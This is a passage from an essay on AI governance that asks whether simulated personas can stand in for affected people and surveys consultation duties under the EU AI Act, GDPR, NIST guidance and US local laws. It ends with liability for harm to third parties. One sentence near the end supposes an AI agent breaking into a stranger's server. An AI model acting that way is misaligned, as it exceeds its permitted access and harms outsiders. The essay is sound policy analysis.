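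Digital twins built from long interviews may do better. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) mentions a study that made such twins of more than 1,000 people and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on a major American social survey. But the method requires interviewing people first, so it cannot help a vendor that has never met the families.

### What a team can reasonably use them for

The first argument for substitutes is that they cost little. *MetaPersona* (2026) describes a way to generate a set of personas for less than $0.50 per task, although running a simulation with them costs more. A team can also use personas as soon as somebody proposes a product, when the problem it is meant to solve is still easy to change. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) notes that participatory methods for people with complex needs take a lot of resources and are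 difficult to scale. The realistic alternative to a substitute is often no consultation. In the survey of developers, 36 of the 42 who said their system affected non-users had involved none of those non-users.

Those 36 also illustrate the limits of a list, because they already knew that their product affected outsiders. A tool that identifies defendants' children as affected can help a vendor that had not thought of them, but not one that had already decided they were the county's responsibility.

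*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) distinguishes exploratory uses of simulated people, such as generating hypotheses and checking the wording of questions, from using them to replace a human sample or predict how a population will respond. The evidence best supports exploratory uses, because mistakes in them have minor consequences. For example, a team using a model to list possible harms can discard any that make no sense and ask defendants about plausible ones, such as that they may lose custody of their children.

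Teams may not need to simulate identities to get a wide range of answers from a language model. In tests by Wang and colleagues, which included listing possible harms from an imaginary app, random personas with details such as a pet's name usually gave at least as much variety as personas based on race, gender or age. The random personas also avoided caricatures, such as the "Hey girl!" openings GPT-4 produced when prompted to speak as a Black woman.

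Bang and colleagues' results also support using a model to extend a real survey. A county that had polled its residents could give a model the overall results and ask for estimates by age group or party. The county should still check some of the estimates against real answers, particularly for groups that differ from those in the study.

The evidence does not support using simulated people to decide what affected people consider fair or whether they would accept a product. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) warns that a team that audits a system's fairness with synthetic respondents may certify it as free of bias even though the respondents' answers are themselves biased. If a county had a report that simulated families did not object, it would find it harder to justify paying to ask real families.

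Better models will not remove every objection to using them in place of affected people. A model can produce the sentence "do not build this", but nobody owes it a reply, and it cannot complain to a newspaper or sue if the team goes ahead. The Pew Research Center has experimented with simulated respondents but does not use them in its reporting. It accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but still regards asking real people about their views as a core purpose of polling. That applies at least as strongly to a family whose relative may go to jail, because they have an interest in being heard as well as in having their opinion guessed correctly.

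## Laws and policy documents on consulting affected people

A company that can ask a chatbot its questions might not interview affected families unless the law requires it. Lawmakers can require the makers or buyers of a product to name the people it affects, to consult them, or to give them some power over the decision. The 56 guidance documents that Kallina and colleagues reviewed recommend involving stakeholders, but companies don't have to follow guidance. Binding rules are rarer, and few of them require more than naming the people affected.

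### Europe's duty to name affected groups

The European Union's AI Act sets extra rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that courts, police, lenders and welfare offices use. Some organisations must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use such a system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, this duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, "the categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected", the risks of harm to those people, the human oversight, and what they will do if harm occurs. They must then send the results to a national regulator.

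Under the EU's AI Act, a European court service that bought a pretrial score would have to list the groups that the score affects. The wording is broad enough to cover a defendant's children and employer. But the court service decides whom to list, so it will leave out any group it has not thought of, and it does not have to speak to anyone on the list. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96* adds that organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups, but recitals only explain the reasons for a law and do not create duties.

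The European Parliament's version of the EU AI Act included a duty to consult stakeholders, with an exemption for small and medium-sized companies, according to *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025), a survey of American and European laws by two law professors. The final text has no such duty. *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act* (Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues, 2025) compared the recitals with the binding articles and found no obligation to involve affected people beyond informing them. Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct, is the only article that explicitly suggests their participation.

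The assessment also comes late. Article 27 applies to the organisation that uses the system, which may first see it after the vendor has chosen the target variable and trained the model. The court service can still refuse to buy the score or limit its use. A duty to consult would do more good in Article 9, which requires developers to manage risks, but Ullstein and colleagues found no mention of participation there either.

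In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these Article 27 duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems in use before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A court that already uses a risk score could therefore wait until 2030 to record whom the score affects.

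The amendment left the encouragement in Article 95 as it was, apart from a clause on the needs of smaller companies. It also confirmed that the EU's AI Office must write a template for the assessment. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had called stakeholder engagement "essential" to these assessments and asked for public consultation on the template. The AI Office could at least add a question about whom the organisation consulted. The question would not create a legal duty to consult, but officials might find it awkward to report that they had consulted nobody.

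*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is a minimum standard, so member states can demand more of public bodies, whereas the duties on developers are the same throughout the EU. On that reading, the Netherlands could make its cities consult benefit claimants before using a risk score but could not make the developer consult them before building it. A city might still be able to require that consultation in its contract with the developer.

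### Consultation "where appropriate"

Since it took effect in 2018, the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, has required organisations to assess the impact of high-risk processing of personal data before they begin, and to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate". Official guidelines suggest that a simple survey could be enough, which Kaminski and Malgieri call "wholly disappointing and inadequate".

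The term "data subject" also limits who is consulted, because it covers only people whose data the organisation processes. A defendant is a data subject, but the defendant's daughter is one only if the court holds data about her. Peripheral stakeholders who are not accounted for in a model are often missing from its data too. The 2026 amendment lets organisations reuse parts of this data protection assessment in the new one, so some may submit the views of data subjects and see no need to ask anyone else.

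In the United States, the best-known text is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It recommends engaging "potentially impacted communities" when mapping a system's risks, and giving them a way to report problems and appeal outcomes. Kaminski and Malgieri found that NIST had weakened the wording between drafts. An earlier version called for feedback from "external stakeholders", while the final one called for feedback from people "external to the team" that built or deployed the system, so feedback from a colleague in another department would be enough.

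Rules for federal agencies have moved in a similar direction. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, told agencies to consider engaging with community and civil rights organisations when they used AI to distribute benefits. In March 2024, the White House budget office instructed agencies to consult affected communities about AI that could affect people's rights. The memorandum that replaced those instructions in April 2025, M-25-21, refers instead to feedback from end users and the public. An agency could still consult a defendant's family as members of the public, but it can now more easily comply without seeking them out. Neither memorandum binds county courts.

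California's privacy regulator also softened its plans. A discussion draft from December 2023 would have made businesses explain why they had not consulted outsiders on certain uses of AI. Under the text it proposed in November 2024, a risk assessment "may involve" them. Kaminski and Malgieri chose their examples rather than sampling all AI laws, so these cases do not prove a general rule. Still, lawmakers in Europe and the United States considered firmer wording and dropped it, which suggests that the weak duties were deliberate.

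### Three public meetings and a city council vote

Some laws impose firmer duties on public bodies that use surveillance. Under nearly identical laws in Washington State and Colorado, a state agency that intends to use facial recognition must publish an accountability report describing possible effects on civil rights and on marginalised communities. The report must also explain how the agency will receive and answer feedback from individuals affected by the technology and from "the community at large". The agency must take public comments, hold at least three community consultation meetings and consider the issues people raise.

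These laws reach peripheral stakeholders better than the GDPR does, because anyone can come to a meeting whether or not the agency holds their data. Colorado also defines "disproportionately impacted" communities instead of letting officials decide which ones count. For example, a neighbourhood qualifies if more than 40% of its households have low incomes. But an agency can still go ahead as planned after holding three meetings and considering every objection.

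Seattle has a stronger arrangement. City departments need the council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. A seven-person working group assesses how each request would affect privacy and civil liberties, and at least five members must represent organisations that work for groups historically subject to disproportionate surveillance. The working group can only advise, but it does so before the city spends the money, and the elected councillors it advises can refuse the purchase.

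Since 2 December 2026, the EU's amended AI Act has banned supplying systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems without reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. This gives the person depicted, who may never have used the product, a veto over the image. A veto is practical here because each image, unlike a bail ruling, concerns one identifiable person. The ban would have helped some of the people whose pictures Grok altered, but not all, because it does not cover images that leave the intimate parts hidden, such as a picture in a bikini.

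| Text | Whose interests it covers | What it requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | People and groups likely to be affected | Naming them and the risks they face | Organisation using the system |
| GDPR, Article 35 | People whose data the organisation processes | Seeking their views, where appropriate | Organisation processing the data |
| NIST framework | Potentially impacted communities | Nothing, as it is voluntary | Organisation following it |
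| Washington and Colorado facial recognition laws | Affected individuals and the wider community | Public comment and at least three meetings | State agency |
| Seattle surveillance ordinance | Residents, especially heavily surveilled groups | An assessment by a community working group | City council |
| EU ban on intimate images | The person depicted | That person's consent | The person depicted |

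### Little evidence of compliance

Nobody can measure compliance with Article 27 before it applies, but there are signs that organisations are not ready. For *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) interviewed developers, users and experts, and found that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to systematically assess its risks to fundamental rights. The Dutch city's assessment of Avola, which lacked an error rate, is another sign.

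The GDPR's duty has had longer to take effect, but indirect evidence suggests that it has not made consultation routine. Most of the developers in Kallina and colleagues' survey lived in Europe, yet few had involved affected non-users. This does not show that companies broke the law, because some of the systems may not have needed an impact assessment and some of the people affected were probably not data subjects.

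Kaminski and Malgieri describe what the American laws require agencies to do, but not who attended the meetings or whether any agency changed its plans. They do cite a national study of community advisory boards, which advise American police forces on surveillance technology and other matters. The researchers came to question whether many of these boards were useful. The boards often lacked resources, and their advice was usually not binding.

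An auditor could fairly easily check the effect of the meetings held under the Washington and Colorado laws by comparing each agency's draft report with its final one and reading the comments made in between. If only the wording changed, the meetings probably had little effect. If some agencies restricted or dropped a planned use, the auditor could ask officials whether the objections were the reason.

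### Why regulators turned to affected people

Kaminski and Malgieri give five theoretical reasons for involving affected people, and argue that each leads to a different kind of consultation. Applied to a county's pretrial score, the reasons might produce these invitations:

| Reason | Whom the county might invite |
|---|---|
| Democracy: people should help govern technology that affects them | A representative sample of residents |
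| Racial justice: harm falls most heavily on marginalised groups | People from the most heavily policed neighbourhoods |
| Shared privacy: data about one person can expose others | Defendants' relatives |
| Better design: people with experience notice faults | A few former defendants and family members |
| Regulatory design: outsiders can check companies and weak regulators | An independent group with technical advisers |

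A county that has not decided why it is consulting people can easily choose the wrong ones. Five relatives may be enough to find a fault in the target variable, but they do not represent the county's residents as a whole. A representative sample of 50 residents might not include anyone whose parent has been in jail. Kaminski and Malgieri therefore want lawmakers to state their purpose first, though they accept that laws are usually compromises between people with different purposes.

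Kaminski and Malgieri also give a political explanation, which they infer from the wording of the laws and the wider debate, not from interviews with legislators. Campaigners wanted communities to govern technology, while supporters of light regulation wanted companies to manage their own risks. Both groups could support "stakeholder participation", and the result was consultation that helps a company manage risks but does not let anyone refuse the product. This explanation fits the texts well, particularly the phrases "where appropriate" and "may involve".

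Kaminski and Malgieri know of no law that requires a company or agency to adopt what stakeholders recommend, or that explicitly pays for their training and time. Few laws define what it means to represent a community, so the organisation under scrutiny can often choose its own critics. The number of consultations is also a problem, because a group that wanted to influence AI policy in Europe would have to follow the AI Office, the standards bodies, national regulators and the impact assessments of individual organisations. Kaminski and Malgieri expect people to stop taking part if nobody acts on what they say, and warn that consultation may become the token participation that Arnstein criticised.

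They would prefer mandatory consultation and perhaps a veto. If that is politically impossible, they suggest requiring companies to report when they go ahead despite objections. A certain number of objections could also trigger an inspection or a recall. They want public money for participants, because people may hesitate to criticise a company that pays them. Eventually, they would also give affected groups a collective right to contest a system already in use.

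Supporters of stricter rules acknowledge their drawbacks. Small companies may struggle with the cost, and well-funded groups could take over the process. A victims' organisation with lawyers could collect 500 objections to a lenient cut-off in a week, while defendants' families might take months to collect 50. If the number of objections triggered an inspection, it would depend more on how well organised the objectors were than on how much harm was done. Reporting ignored objections seems the best of these proposals to try first, because it costs little and even a single well-argued objection would appear in the report.

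### Elected officials or the people affected

Some critics, including the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), think participation in design is the wrong goal. According to *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024), he argues that participation takes time and money and can lead to worse-informed decisions. These drawbacks may be worth accepting where an institution coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or draws them into a shared scheme of cooperation. Himmelreich denies that AI itself does any of these things. He argues that it is coercive only in areas that were already coercive, such as courts, and that the pervasive effects come from the social structures around it. He would instead seek democratic control of AI through public deliberation and by repairing existing democratic institutions.

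Maas and Moreno Inglés agree that involving everybody is neither feasible nor desirable, and defend involving representative groups instead. They argue that AI is coercive in a broader sense, because nobody in a modern society can opt out of the hospitals, banks and courts that use it. They also argue that AI can't be separated from its social effects, because a developer who defines "fair" in a system's code has already affected how institutions treat particular groups.

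The reply about coercion is true, but it doesn't settle whom to consult, because if everyone is subject to AI in this broad sense, everyone has the same claim. The pretrial case meets even a narrow definition of coercion, since courts jail people, so Himmelreich's own condition seems to hold there. He could answer that voters have already authorised the court, and that elected county commissioners should decide whether it uses a score. Like the unaffected legislator in the thought experiment by Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, commissioners have authority because people elected them, whether or not the score affects them personally.

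Existing institutions have a mixed record of protecting peripheral stakeholders. Political pressure stopped Boston's school timetable, even though parents had no part in designing it. The EU's ban on intimate images also supports Himmelreich's position, because legislators protected people outside the product without putting them on a design team. In the Dutch benefits affair, however, parliament and the courts contributed to the harm. Elected officials seem most likely to protect peripheral stakeholders when those people are numerous or the harm is easy to photograph, but children cannot vote, and families with a relative in jail are a small minority in most counties.

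Maas and Moreno Inglés also criticise participation as companies now practise it. They draw on the idea of domination, meaning exposure to somebody else's arbitrary power. The subjects of a kind dictator are still dominated, because he could stop being kind at any time. Similarly, people who take part in design at a developer's invitation depend on the developer, who can ignore their advice or stop inviting them. Maas and Moreno Inglés want the law to remove this dependence, because good intentions do not.

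They do not think a law could list the right stakeholders for every product, since even two hospitals in one country may work differently. Instead, the law would require an independent person or body trained in stakeholder inclusion to join the design process. This party would suggest whom to involve and check what developers did with the advice. Developers would have to disclose the advice and their response, and participants could contest it.

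This proposal is practical and would bring outsiders in earlier than Article 27 does. Its success depends on who hires the independent party. A vendor that pays the independent party and can replace it the next year keeps much of the power the proposal is meant to remove. A regulator could instead appoint the independent party and charge the vendor. The independent party might also overlook some groups, but it would have less reason to than a product manager with a deadline.

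Their other suggestion is to change who owns AI, for example through cooperatives that belong to workers and users, or through public ownership at the most local workable level. They recognise that this is a large task with no clear plan yet. It may also fail to help peripheral stakeholders. A cooperative answers to its members, and a defendant's child would not be one. American counties that buy risk scores, the Pasco sheriff's office and the Dutch tax authority are all public bodies already. Public ownership gives voters some control, but this helps families only as much as voters care about them.

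The two sides disagree less than the title of Himmelreich's paper suggests. Neither wants a mass vote on every product, and both want stronger public institutions. They differ on whether being affected by a product gives people a claim to influence it beyond the claim they have as citizens. Seattle's ordinance partly satisfies both sides because representatives of affected groups examine the technology and elected councillors decide.

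### Paying for harm afterwards

Lawmakers can also protect outsiders by making companies pay the people they harm, instead of telling companies whom to consult. In the United States, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

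The term "third parties" is promising for peripheral stakeholders because it covers people who have no contract with the company. Liability also avoids the main weakness of Article 27 because it does not depend on the company identifying affected groups in advance. People the company never thought of can still bring a claim, which gives it a financial reason to find out who they are.

Consulting affected people helps a company learn how its product harms them, while liability gives it a financial reason to prevent the harm. Suppose a product costs each of 1,000 households $5,000, and the company could prevent this by spending $1 million on interviews and a redesign. Spending that money would save the company money only if more than a fifth of the households would otherwise win full compensation. If only a tenth won, the company would owe $500,000, which is less than the cost of preventing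 the harm.

Many households would not succeed, because a family has to know that the product exists, prove that it caused their loss and afford a lawyer. Kaminski and Malgieri cite a study by France's data protection authority, which found that people who complain to such authorities are mostly men with good education, income and social position. They think it plausible that such men are also over-represented among people who contest automated decisions. The payment may also come from someone other than the people responsible, as in the Pasco settlement, which an insurance fund paid.

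The phrase "unintended actions" could exclude much of the harm to families. It clearly covers an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's server, but it fits a pretrial score less well. A score that labels a defendant high risk works as its makers intended, even if the defendant's children then lose a month of care. If Congress ever passed the bill, courts would have to decide how far the phrase extends.

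Even a family that won compensation would have a different right from one that was consulted beforehand. Compensation lets the company choose the product and then pay for the damage, a veto lets affected people stop the product, and consultation gives them a chance to change it but no guarantee. Money can replace lost wages fairly well but is a poor substitute for a month with a parent, and it can come years late, as it did for the children in the Dutch benefits affair.

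A county could require its vendor both to consult families before choosing the target variable and to compensate them for specified kinds of harm. The vendor would then have a reason to act on what the families said. But the county would also have to accept some liability, because a defendant's sister who wants court reminders instead of a score is objecting to the county's decision, and a claim against the vendor can't change that decision.
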